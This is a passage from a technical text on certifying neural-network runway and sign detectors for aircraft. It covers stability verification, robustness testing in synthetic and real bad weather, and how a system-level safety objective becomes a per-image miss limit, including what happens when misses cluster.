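Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they lose accuracy. Ladner and colleagues trained classifiers this way on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained for noise of 2 grey levels was correct on 83.5% of images, and both correct and provably stable on 66.0%. For a network trained for 8 levels, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

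The tools can be wrong, and eight of the 13 received penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, including the winner, which had one. Verifiers are also usually based on exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds at every step, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on the aircraft. Valot and colleagues address part of this problem by requiring the deployed model to match the trained one bit for bit. Any stability test that used the trained model's actual outputs then applies to the deployed model too, which is most of what IMP-09 requires.

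Each proof also applies only to a single image and its close neighbours, a restriction that faster tools would not remove. EASA accordingly describes formal methods as promising but apparently "limited to local evaluations". A proof for one view of a runway doesn't cover the view half a second later, because the image has changed far more than noise could change it. A developer can cover the whole input space with a fine grid when a model has a handful of inputs, but not when the input is an image. To meet LM-12, the applicant has to draw images from across the ODD, test or prove stability around each, and estimate the share that pass. That estimate is statistical even if every individual result is a proof.

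### Justifying the size of the perturbation

ISO/IEC describe two ways to find the perturbations. A top-down analysis starts from the intended conditions and breaks them into parts, such as weather and lighting. A bottom-up analysis starts from disturbances seen in real data. For small changes to the image, both lead to measuring the camera. Fog, snow and night change the scene, so they belong under robustness.

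Of the small changes to an image, noise is the easiest to measure. The developer points the camera at an evenly lit surface, takes several hundred pictures, and calculates how much each pixel varies between them. Elboher and colleagues list thermal noise and shot noise among the sources of noise. Shot noise arises because light arrives in separate photons, and its standard deviation is the square root of the number of photons a pixel collects.

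Suppose a pixel in daylight reaches full brightness at 10,000 collected electrons, and the electronics add an error of 5 electrons. At half brightness the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5{,}000+5^2}\approx71$ electrons, or 0.7% of full scale. At dusk the camera amplifies the signal 16 times, so 625 electrons count as full brightness. The standard deviation at half brightness is then 18 electrons, or 2.9% of full scale.

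Only the noise that reaches the network matters. If the software averages a 4,000-pixel-wide image down to 256 pixels, each new pixel combines about 244 old ones, and the daylight noise falls to 0.00045. But a proof needs a limit that covers every pixel, and the largest of 196,608 random errors is typically about 4.6 standard deviations, so $\varepsilon$ must be about 0.002 in daylight and 0.009 at dusk. Cohen and colleagues could prove 97% of boxes stable at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0004. Even for this small network and a good camera, realistic noise requires a limit five times larger in daylight and more than twenty times larger at dusk. Sampling avoids this problem because the developer can add noise with the measured distribution.

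The developer can estimate motion blur using a gyroscope beside the camera. If vibration turns the camera at 2 degrees per second and the exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, a point near the centre of the example camera's image smears over 0.7 pixels. For brightness, the developer can log how far the exposure control overshoots or undershoots when the aircraft flies out of a cloud's shadow.

These sizes change together. A camera at dusk uses more amplification and a longer exposure, so noise and blur both increase, and testing each alone at its daylight value would miss the combination. The developer needs a separate set of sizes for each lighting band in the ODD, with a margin for ageing sensors and for differences between cameras of the same model. Recordings from flight tests can show whether the margins were wide enough, and may reveal disturbances that nobody listed, such as flicker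 from LED runway lights.

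## Robustness in adverse and unfamiliar conditions

Fog, snow and darkness change an image far more than sensor noise does. Robustness tests for these conditions measure how well the detector still performs, because checking whether the predicted bounding box has moved by more than a pixel means little when haze hides half the runway. Objective LM-13 requires the applicant to carry out and document such tests on the trained model.

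### What LM-13 adds to stability

The ISO/IEC standards use the word "robustness" for both ideas and define it as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no camera system can do. EASA limits its general definition to foreseeable conditions, and covers ordinary inputs under LM-12 and adverse ones under LM-13. The first three definitions below are EASA's, and the other two follow common usage.

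| Kind of input | Meaning | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | A rare value of one ODD parameter | The sun just above the horizon |
| Corner case | Rare values of two or more parameters at once | The same low sun on a wet runway |
| Outlier | A value outside the range of at least one parameter | A 5-degree approach when the ODD ends at 4 |
| Out-of-distribution case | An image unlike the training data | A new design of approach lights |
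| Adversarial case | An input that somebody altered to cause an error | A runway pattern painted on a field |

Edge and corner cases lie inside the ODD, so the detector must reach its acceptable level of performance on them. An applicant promises no performance on outliers, and the sensible response is to recognise them and withhold guidance. Out-of-distribution cases are difficult because every ODD parameter can be within range. For example, if the ODD doesn't list the type of approach lights as a parameter, checking the parameters won't reveal that an image with unfamiliar lights is unusual.

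Corner cases are scarce in any test set that follows natural frequencies. Suppose an ODD has six independent parameters, and each takes a rare value in 5% of images. About 3.3% of images then combine two or more rare values. A test set of 2,000 images would contain about 66 such images, or roughly five for each of the 15 possible pairs of parameters. Developers therefore have to seek out corner cases or create them.

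Adversarial cases need a directed search because ordinary weather is very unlikely to produce them. Their importance depends on what an attacker can reach. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues argue in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that nobody could systematically alter large parts of the images in which their detector looks for other aircraft. This argument is weaker for runway detection, because an attacker may have access to the ground beneath the approach.

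### Absolute and relative scores

Let $P_0$ be the detector's score on clear images, and $P_{c,s}$ its score under condition $c$ at severity $s$, on a scale from 1 to $S$. The score could be average precision or the share of runways found. The usual measures are:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Absolute score | $P_{c,s}$ |
| Score relative to clear images | $P_{c,s}/P_0$ |
| Mean over severities | $\bar P_c=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}P_{c,s}$ |
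| Worst condition | $\min_c \bar P_c$ |
| First severity below a limit $L$ | $\min\{s: P_{c,s}<L\}$ |

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues extended the mean and relative scores to object detection, using 15 kinds of image corruption at five severities each. Standard detectors kept only 30 to 60% of their performance on clean images.

The absolute and relative scores can rank two detectors in opposite orders. Here are the percentages of runways that two imaginary detectors find as haze thickens:

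| Detector | Clear | Haze 1 | Haze 2 | Haze 3 | Haze 4 | Haze 5 | Mean in haze | Mean relative to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 96 | 93 | 88 | 78 | 60 | 83 | 85 |
| B | 85 | 84 | 82 | 80 | 77 | 72 | 79 | 93 |

Detector A finds more runways in haze on average, but B has the better relative score, mostly because it finds fewer in clear air. Which detector does better also depends on the limit. With a limit of 90%, A first falls short at severity 3, while B falls short even in clear air. With a limit of 70%, A first falls short at severity 5 and B never does.

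Whether a relative score counts hits or misses can also change which detector scores better. If one runway detector's hit rate drops from 99% to 95% and another's drops from 80% to 72%, the first keeps more of its hits (96% versus 90%), but its misses grow by a factor of 5, compared with 1.4 for the second. For acceptance, the absolute score at a stated severity is safer, because a detector that performs poorly in all conditions can still have a good relative score. Relative scores are more useful for diagnosis, because they show which condition reduces performance most.

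### Severity at first failure

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, apply the last measure to single images. They raise the strength of a synthetic distortion from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5% and record the first strength at which the detector fails. The average over all images is the average first failure coefficient:

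$$\mathrm{AFFC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\min\{i: f(x_i)\not\approx f(x)\}$$

Here $x_i$ is image $x$ with a distortion of strength $i$, $N$ is the number of images, and $\not\approx$ means that the class has changed or the new box overlaps too little with the old one.

They tested four detectors with seven distortions on 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras. Averaged over all the distortions, Faster R-CNN reached 71.9%, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. These are the separate results for the two YOLO versions, in per cent:

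| Distortion | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| Rain | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Snow | 19.3 | 15.1 |
| Sun flare | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Shadow | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Brightening | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Darkening | 88.5 | 90.5 |

Faster R-CNN's large lead is probably real, but 100 images are too few to show whether a half-point difference between the YOLO versions is real. The formula also has the same weakness as the stability definition, because a detector that keeps drawing boxes around the wrong object in thick fog would score well.

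Pettersen and Zhu suggest that Faster R-CNN's average first failure in fog, 70%, can serve as a limit for safe operation. But many images fail before the average, so a low percentile would be a better basis for a limit. The standard deviation for Detectron2 in fog was 25 percentage points. If first failures had that spread around a mean of 70% and followed a normal distribution, one image in ten would fail before 38% and one in a hundred before 12%. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that the average may need to be combined with the standard deviation.

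### Creating bad weather

Blur, noise and brightness changes require only arithmetic on the pixels. Realistic fog also requires the distance to everything in the picture. The standard optical model mixes the light $J$ from an object with the light $A$ that the fog scatters towards the camera:

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

where $I$ is the brightness the camera records, $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which makes it about $3/\beta$. The model can therefore reproduce a stated visibility. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool used it in 2018 to add fog to street scenes for which they had depth estimates.

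If the visibility is 3 kilometres and the runway differs from the grass by 100 grey levels in clear air, the difference falls to 37 levels at 1 kilometre, 5 at 3 kilometres, and a quarter of a level at 6 kilometres, which an 8-bit camera can't record. A filter that applies uniform haze to the whole image gets the contrast wrong at nearly every distance. If the ODD allows a distance of 6 kilometres with a visibility of 3 kilometres, the test set will include images with no trace of the runway. EASA's definition of an ODD lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another, so the applicant can tie the maximum distance to the visibility.

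Rain and snow are harder to simulate. Rain leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the tarmac, and settled snow covers the runway markings, an effect that adding white flecks to a summer image doesn't reproduce. In Pettersen and Zhu's experiment, the confidence scores of all four detectors dropped abruptly at rain strengths of about 40% and 60%. In snow, the scores collapsed within the first 2.5% of the strength scale and then gradually recovered. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these changes to the image software because every detector reacted at the same points. They add that users would have to calibrate the strength scale against visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres before any limit would be meaningful in real conditions.

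There seems to be no published comparison of a runway detector's miss rates in synthetic and real fog. In 2020 Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic distortions often carried over little or not at all to natural changes in the images. Results can differ even between two synthetic image sources, as the LARD 2.0 detector trained only on X-Plane showed.

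Results from a synthetic-weather test are harder to interpret when the detector was also trained on synthetic weather. Pettersen and Zhu also examined four versions of a detector that finds cones for an autonomous racing car. Additional training that included synthetic images of all seven conditions raised the overall coefficient from 83.9% to 89.6% and the sun-flare coefficient from 65% to 92.5%. In snow, every retrained version did worse than the original. A later version, trained further on natural pictures of bad weather, showed no additional overall gain. The natural pictures may not have helped, or they may have improved performance in real weather in a way the synthetic test couldn't detect.

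Synthetic weather is still useful for finding weaknesses. If a detector fails in light artificial haze, the developer knows what to examine first in flight. To use synthetic images as evidence of a miss rate, the developer should first fly approaches in measured visibility, recreate that visibility on clear images of the same approaches, and check that the miss rates on the real and synthetic images agree. Synthetic images could then cover visibilities between those flown.

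### A runway network by day and night

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, includes a small test of unfamiliar conditions. It studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The system's neural network takes an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. It does not detect objects with bounding boxes.

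The images come from the X-Plane simulator and show one runway, at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. Stanford researchers trained four networks on about 45,000 images each, one for each lighting condition, and a fifth on all 179,000 images together. The table gives the mean squared error of each network on about 6,600 test images per condition:

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
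|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on afternoon data did almost as well in the morning and under cloud as in the afternoon, but at night its error was 21 times as large. A developer who had not tested it at night might have concluded that it copes with unfamiliar light. Success in several new conditions is therefore weak evidence of success in another, especially when the conditions tested all resemble the training data.

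Unfamiliarity explains only part of the error at night. The night network was trained on 45,000 night images and still scored 21.6, far worse than any daytime network on its own condition, so these night images are also harder. The network trained on all conditions did better, at 15.7, but it had four times as much data in total, so the table can't show whether the amount or the variety helped.

The last row shows that one network can handle all four conditions after training on all of them. Paul and colleagues take this as an example of generalisation across diverse conditions, but the other rows are better evidence about unfamiliar conditions. In those rows, every network failed when it moved between day and night. The broadly trained network also had a higher error under cloud than the overcast network, at 2.7 compared with 1.2.

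The last network's average error over the four conditions is 6.4, which doesn't describe any of them well. Its worst-condition score of 15.7 is more informative. The weight given to night in an average should depend on how often the aircraft lands in the dark, which should be considered when setting the acceptable levels.

These errors cannot be converted directly into distances, because the loss combines squared metres with squared degrees. If the loss is the sum of the two squared errors and nearly all of it comes from position, then 3.3 corresponds to a typical error of 1.8 metres, 15.7 to 4 metres and 68.9 to 8.3 metres. If nearly all of it came from heading, the typical errors would be the same numbers in degrees. Acceptance criteria would therefore need separate limits for position and heading.

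The researchers' image preparation also shows how a synthetic test can mislead. They shrank each picture to 8 by 16 pixels and shifted its pixel values to average 0.5. Adding equal brightness to every pixel of the original would therefore leave the network's input unchanged, unless some pixels reached black or white. The afternoon network would pass such a test and still fail at night, when different parts of the scene are bright.

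Pettersen and Zhu found that their detectors withstood darkening up to a strength of about 90%, and they infer from this that the models can work effectively at night. Street detectors may well do so, but darkened daytime images are poor evidence for it because they lack the glare, lamps and amplified sensor noise of a real night.

### What MLEAP tried

EASA set up MLEAP, the research project behind *Machine Learning Application Approval*, to find practical ways to meet the agency's objectives. Over two years, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tested methods on three aviation functions. One transcribes radio messages between pilots and controllers, another finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and the third, ACAS Xu, steers drones away from other aircraft. The conclusions are the consortium's and don't bind EASA.

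The damage detector is the closest of the three to a runway detector. The consortium tested a YOLOv5 model on 522 images with blur, noise and added brightness at strengths from 0 to 9. Average precision fell sharply under every distortion. The model generally tolerated somewhat stronger distortion for one class of dent than for the other, and in one blur test its precision on that class levelled off at around 30%. The consortium suspects that the training data are imbalanced or that one class is harder to learn, and suggests adding more data or artificial variations of the existing images.

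These results identify the weaker class, but they are a weaker guide to performance in a hangar. Each step of motion blur smeared the picture by another 10 pixels, and a typical dent was 40 to 50 pixels wide, so by step 5 the smear was as long as the dent. In the earlier example of a vibrating camera, the smear was 0.7 pixels. The consortium's own advice for such tests, published by EASA, is to plot performance against severity and have an expert judge whether the images are still realistic at the point where performance becomes inadequate. Without that judgement, it is unclear whether a collapse at step 3 is a serious defect or has no practical importance.

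In the radio tests, speeding up the recordings did limited harm until they were about 25% shorter. Beyond that, KALDI, one of the two transcribers, got worse faster than the other. The consortium then combined fast speech with foreign accents, a corner case as EASA defines it. KALDI's word error rate for German speakers was already 0.91 at normal speed, against a project target of 0.10, and rose only to about 0.97 as the speech got faster. A relative measure would make KALDI look robust here because its performance at normal speed was already so poor that it could hardly get worse.

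Formal verification gave much clearer results for ACAS Xu than for the damage detector because each ACAS Xu network takes only a few numbers as input, all with fixed limits. Verification can therefore cover the whole ODD, including rare combinations of values. Of the ten properties checked, the verifier proved seven and found counterexamples to three. For the damage detector, formal analysis showed that bounding boxes were stable when pixels in and around a dent changed by about one grey level, but it gave no meaningful result for larger changes.

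EASA's *MLEAP* (2024), the project's executive summary, compares statistical, formal and empirical methods. It rates statistical testing as suitable for exploring corner cases and formal methods as a possible supplement. It reserves empirical methods, which rely on field trials and expert judgement, for very specific catastrophic scenarios. The consortium therefore recommends statistical tests near the borders of the operational design domain (ODD) for LM-13, along with dangerous scenarios that experts construct by hand.

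This is reasonable advice, but the consortium regards a system as robust if the drop in performance is "sufficiently low" and gives no general rule for deciding what that means. It also warns that few tools help developers assemble the right test data.

### How large a drop to tolerate

Wozniak, Segura and Mazo (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of AI-Based 2D Object Detection Systems*, offer a procedure that does end in a pass or a fail. They developed it on a traffic camera and a detector of lesions in medical scans, using the goal-question-metric approach, in which every measurement has to answer a question that follows from a stated goal. It has seven tasks:

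1. List the adverse conditions and how often each occurs.
2. Rate each one by multiplying exposure, likelihood and severity, each on a scale from 1 to 5.
3. Check which of the conditions the test images already contain.
4. Generate images for the missing ones.
5. Measure the detector's performance on the original and the altered images.
6. Measure how different the two sets of images are.
7. Compare the drop in performance with a tolerance that depends on that difference.

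For the medical detector, a domain expert judged that people could still read the scans properly up to an image difference of $d=0.25$, on a scale where 0 means identical. The tolerance was

$$\epsilon(d)=\begin{cases}0.01 & \text{if } d\le 0.25\\ d & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The altered scans had a difference of 0.154, so the detector could lose at most 0.01 in average precision and still pass. Its average precision fell from 0.34 to 0.246, so it failed.

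The failure is clear, but the rule becomes far too lenient for larger differences. It allows the detector's score to fall by 0.01 at $d=0.25$, but by 0.26 at $d=0.26$. The score on clean scans was only 0.34, so once the difference reached 0.34, the detector could find nothing and still pass. Requiring an absolute minimum score alongside the tolerance would prevent this.

A distance calculated over the whole image also suits runways badly because a distant runway occupies so little of the image. At 6 kilometres, the example runway fills a box of 15 by 35 pixels in an image of 12 million. A patch of glare just large enough to cover it would alter less than 0.01% of the image, so $d$ would be close to zero even though the runway was hidden. The developer would have to measure the difference around the runway itself.

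Wozniak and colleagues discussed the method with five practitioners at the testing company Kereval. The most common problem they raised with existing methods was choosing a performance threshold, which three of them mentioned. Some had avoided it on earlier projects by making the distortions more and more severe. The group also doubted that testers could make daytime images look like night at a reasonable cost, and collecting real images is expensive too.

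Gariel and colleagues would set maximum rates of misses and false alarms for particular kinds of weather, light and distance. They would allow weaker performance in situations that are both rare and less dangerous. Their own aircraft detector had an average precision of 79% on 379 images, but it did worse at long range than close up, a difference that a single limit on average performance would hide. They don't give values for the maximum rates, which have to be based on the consequences of a miss or a false alarm for the aircraft.

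## From a safety objective to a per-image miss limit

To base a miss limit on consequences, an analyst has to know how often the aircraft can tolerate a failure and how many missed images cause one. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works this out for a detector of airport signs. The paper gives the clearest published route from an aircraft-level objective to a number that a developer can check on test images. A NASA group that included Pai had earlier listed the evidence that applicants should collect, in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), but did not specify how much is enough.

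### Allocating the objective

The detector looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. When it finds one, a warning tells the crew that they are approaching a restricted area, such as a one-way taxiway or a road. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so the system is a second line of defence, and a missing or false warning is only a minor failure condition. The objective is therefore $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. (The same system can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out.)

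Safety engineers divide an objective among the parts of a system with a fault tree, a diagram that puts the failure condition at the top and traces it down to its possible causes. Where any one of several causes could produce the failure, their probabilities roughly add, so their shares must total no more than the objective. In Pai's tree, a wrong or missing warning can result from hardware faults, the cockpit warning unit, the controller that issues the warning, or the sign detector. The tree leaves out coding errors in ordinary software, as is usual. It does include a probability for the detector's errors, which Pai acknowledges departs from normal practice.

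The detector's share is $4\times10^{-4}$ per flight, a tenth of what the objective allows over a four-hour flight. An aircraft encounters two of these signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the share to $2\times10^{-4}$. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes sense only if the limit applies to each sign. The share also has to cover false warnings, but Pai allocates all of it to missed signs to keep the example simple. Pai acknowledges that the resulting requirements are more optimistic than they should be.

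### Six detections in twelve images

The detector gets several chances to find each sign, and the number depends on how early the warning must come. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, the brakes can slow the aircraft at 6 m/s², and detection starts at 85 metres at most. The aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. It covers the remaining 19 metres in 1.2 seconds, which gives the detector twelve images at ten images a second.

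Software then counts the images in which the detector found the sign, and confirms the sign if there are at least six, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign when seven or more of the twelve images are misses. If $p$ is the miss probability for one image and the images are independent, the number of misses $M$ follows a binomial distribution, and

$$P(M\ge7)=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

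Each term is the number of ways to choose which $i$ images are misses, multiplied by the probability of any one such pattern. These are the terms for two values of $p$:

| Misses among twelve images | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.124$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | $4.68\times10^{-5}$ | $1.84\times10^{-4}$ |
| 8 | $3.2\times10^{-6}$ | $1.63\times10^{-5}$ |
| 9 or more | $1.7\times10^{-7}$ | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Total | $5.02\times10^{-5}$ | $2.02\times10^{-4}$ |

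A miss probability of 0.124 reaches the objective of $2\times10^{-4}$ (the slight excess comes from rounding). Pai sets the limit at 0.1, at which the system would miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the objective. Part of the margin covers the difference between the miss rate measured in a test and the true rate.

Requiring fewer detections would permit a weaker detector but also let more false signs through. The table gives the highest miss probability that meets the objective under three rules. The last column assumes the detector reports a sign that isn't there in 5% of images, independently from image to image.

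| Detections needed | Highest miss probability per image | Chance of confirming a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 0.172 | $1.8\times10^{-4}$ |
| 6 of 12 | 0.124 | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| 7 of 12 | 0.083 | $5.0\times10^{-7}$ |

(Pai reads a range of about 0.087 to 0.177 off a graph for these rules. Solving the sum numerically gives slightly lower values at both ends.)

The developer must achieve a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, which is equivalent to a recall of at least 0.9. If a miss counts as an error of 1 and a hit as 0, the model's expected error in operation equals its miss probability, so Pai also limits that expected error to 0.124. He suggests that future work could divide this figure between misses due to poor robustness and all other misses.

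Another requirement, which is harder to defend, limits the share of misses in any set of twelve images to 0.187, the mean plus one standard deviation when $p$ is 0.1. Three misses are enough to break this requirement, so a detector that exactly met the per-image limit would break it at 11% of signs, even though the confirmation software tolerates six misses. The 0.187 limit could serve as a warning threshold during development, but not as a pass mark for every encounter.

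### The studies behind the example

The example comes from *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, in which Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel described three variants of a hypothetical sign reader. The first reads signs aloud to the pilot and needs only development assurance level D. The second warns the crew and then brakes (level C), and the third steers an aircraft with no pilot (level B or A). They required 95% "precision" from the network but defined it as correct detections divided by the number of true signs, which is recall. They also said they chose the system's numbers arbitrarily.

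If misses are independent, the binomial sum shows that a recall of 0.95 would lead to about one missed sign in two million, a rate 400 times lower than the warning function can tolerate. Without the derivation, nobody could have known that this arbitrary recall was stricter than the warning needed, or whether it was strict enough for the aircraft with no pilot.

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, raised the system to level C by adding a second, different network and blocking the output when the two disagree. They counted two boxes as agreeing if their IoU was at least 0.32. They chose this threshold from the test results because it kept the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not relate it to a limit on missed or false signs.

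*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) introduced the fault tree. Pai keeps its probability budgets and twelve images but makes two corrections. The paper treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, although a warning can fail to appear while every part of the system is running normally. It also used a Poisson distribution, which suits rare events with no upper limit on their number, and obtained a per-image miss probability of 0.19 with five detections needed. At that miss probability, the binomial probability of fewer than five detections in twelve images is $4.0\times10^{-4}$, twice the objective.

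### When misses come together

The binomial sum multiplies the probabilities of separate misses, which is valid only if one miss does not make another more likely. Pai concedes that this does not hold for a taxiing aircraft, which captures twelve images of the same sign in the same light within 1.2 seconds. In the worst case, the system detects the sign in all twelve images or in none. The chance of missing the sign is then 0.1, which is 500 times the objective, although recall is still 0.9.

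Errors in successive images are neither fully independent nor fully dependent. A joint report by EASA and Daedalean distinguishes two kinds. Some are quirks of the network that changing a single pixel might correct, and these should be nearly independent from one image to the next. Others arise because training data were sparse or the scene is hard, and these come in clusters. Missing a sign in glare is an error of the second kind.

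Even slight clustering can invalidate the derivation. Suppose all twelve images have the same outcome in a small share of encounters and independent outcomes in the rest. With $p$ at 0.1, the system no longer meets the objective once that share exceeds 0.15%, or about one encounter in 670.

A gentler model lets every encounter have its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the average miss probability is $\mu$ and the correlation between any two images is $\rho$, then

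$$P(M=m)=\binom{12}{m}\frac{B(m+a,\;12-m+b)}{B(a,b)},\qquad a=\mu\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho},\quad b=(1-\mu)\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With $\mu$ at 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation between images | Chance of missing the sign | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | $1.8\times10^{-4}$ | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | 2.2 |
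| 0.1 | $8.1\times10^{-3}$ | 41 |
| 0.5 | $7.3\times10^{-2}$ | 360 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the detector would need a miss probability just under 0.9% to meet the objective, or a recall of about 99.1% instead of 90%.

A developer can estimate $\rho$ from recorded encounters, because the variance of the number of misses is $12\mu(1-\mu)(1+11\rho)$. This variance is 1.08 for independent images and 2.27 at a correlation of 0.1. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero would take at least several hundred encounters. Even a good estimate of $\rho$ wouldn't be enough, because the shape of the distribution also matters. The example in which 0.15% of encounters share one outcome has a correlation of only 0.0015, yet it uses up the whole objective.

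A Markov chain accounts for the order of the images by making the chance of a miss depend on whether the system missed the previous image. Suppose a miss follows a miss 55% of the time and follows a hit 5% of the time. The overall miss rate is still 10%, and the average run of misses lasts only 2.2 images, but the system would miss 1.5% of signs, 76 times the objective.

Separating the conditions that cause the clustering is probably the most useful approach for setting requirements. Suppose one encounter in 20 takes place in low sun, and the detector misses half of its images in low sun and 7.9% in other conditions. Overall recall is 0.9, so the detector passes. But seven or more misses occur in 39% of low-sun encounters, so the system misses about 1.9% of all signs. Even if only one encounter in 1,000 took place in low sun, the signs missed in those encounters alone would exceed the objective.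 Measuring recall separately in low sun would reveal the problem.

Pai defends the derivation on the grounds that the requirements meet the objective by construction and that the binomial model is used only to set them. To verify them, the applicant must use realistic, correlated images and may not assume independence. Pai adds that random misses lie between the best case, where the detector is always right, and the worst, where it is consistently wrong.

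The first ground is circular, since the construction assumes independence. The second is stronger, because the paper's requirements also include the original limit of $2\times10^{-4}$ missed signs. A detector with clustered misses could pass the recall requirement but would fail this limit in a large enough test of whole encounters. Recall of 0.9 is therefore a reasonable target for development, but the evidence of safety has to come from tests of whole encounters. A recall of 0.9 is also not necessary, because a detector that missed exactly four images in every set of twelve would have a recall of only 0.67 and never miss a sign.

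### Failure probability for a deterministic model

Although a trained detector is deterministic, Pai can give it a failure probability because the images it meets vary at random. If image $x$ occurs with probability $\Pr(x)$, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 when the detector gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, then

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

This is the share of wrong outputs over an endless series of operational images. EASA's report with Daedalean similarly treats the network as a sensor, whose errors an engineer can describe only on average.

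By the same definition, ordinary software also has a failure probability, but avionics standards assign it none and rely on a rigorous process instead. The definition therefore isn't enough to decide whether a neural network should be assigned one. In practice, that depends on whether anyone can measure it. A 10% miss rate can be measured with a few hundred images, whereas a rare software bug is unlikely to appear in so few tests.

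The probability also depends on the conditions in which the aircraft operates. A detector that misses 5% of images by day and 30% at night would have an average miss rate of 6.3% for an operator with 5% of its images at night, and 15% for one with 40% at night. It would meet the limit of 0.124 (12.4%) for the first operator but exceed it for the second. An applicant who states a failure probability must therefore also state the mix of conditions it is based on, and check that the mix holds in service.

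Supporters of process rigour also argue that design errors repeat. A detector that always missed the same sign, and only that sign, out of 5,000 would meet the objective of $2\times10^{-4}$ if aircraft met all the signs equally often. But on an aircraft that taxied past that sign every day, the detector would miss it every day, whereas random hardware faults spread the risk over the fleet. Engineers who found such an error in conventional code would correct it, however little it added to the average miss rate.

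Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, ask the applicant both to follow a development process suited to the assurance level and to estimate the failure probability over the whole ODD. They give the estimate more weight. They compare it to hardware qualification and argue that a certifying team strictly needs only the finished model and a set of test data the developers never saw from development. On this view, training records are good practice but perhaps not critical.

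That goes too far for a detector whose errors repeat. We need a failure probability to explain why recall should be 0.9 and not 0.8, but it is a poor reason to leave a known error in place. Finding such errors requires knowledge of the data and the training. This matters beyond these papers because Pai reports that parts of his work have informed the committees writing ED-324.

### What changes for a runway

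The same method applies to a runway detector, but almost all the numbers change. The first difference is in the fault tree. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021), from a project of Daedalean and the FAA, has one tree for guidance that disappears without any indication and another for guidance that is wrong without any indication. Missed runways and false boxes therefore fall under different failure conditions, each with its own limit.

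A single miss limit is less meaningful for a detector that works over a long range. The sign detector works within 85 metres, but a runway detector's miss probability changes over an approach of several kilometres. Durand and colleagues treated a missed runway as a major failure condition and allowed their runway detector, for an autonomous cargo aircraft, one failure in 10,000 approaches. At one approach per flight hour, their limit is ten times looser than the usual $10^{-5}$ per flight hour for large aeroplanes.

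They then estimated the failure probability by sampling combinations of distance and glide angle, up to 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) from the runway. They deliberately stopped the search early to illustrate a shortfall, and got $5.8\times10^{-3}$, 58 times the limit. One remedy they suggest is to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles, which would delay the start of guidance. About 18% of the distances in their assumed distribution lie beyond that point, so nearly all the failures would have to lie there for the remedy to work.

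Durand and colleagues compare that figure directly with a limit per approach, although each sample is a single view of the runway. An approach contains many views, and a miss in one of them need not matter. Pai's confirmation step relates misses per image to failures per approach, but somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second and taking 20 images a second records about 1,570 images between 6 kilometres and 500 metres, or 130 sets of twelve. If misses are independent and each image has a miss probability of $p=0.1$, the software has a 0.65% chance of failing to confirm the runway in at least one set. Keeping that chance to $2\times10^{-4}$ would require $p$ to be about 0.059.

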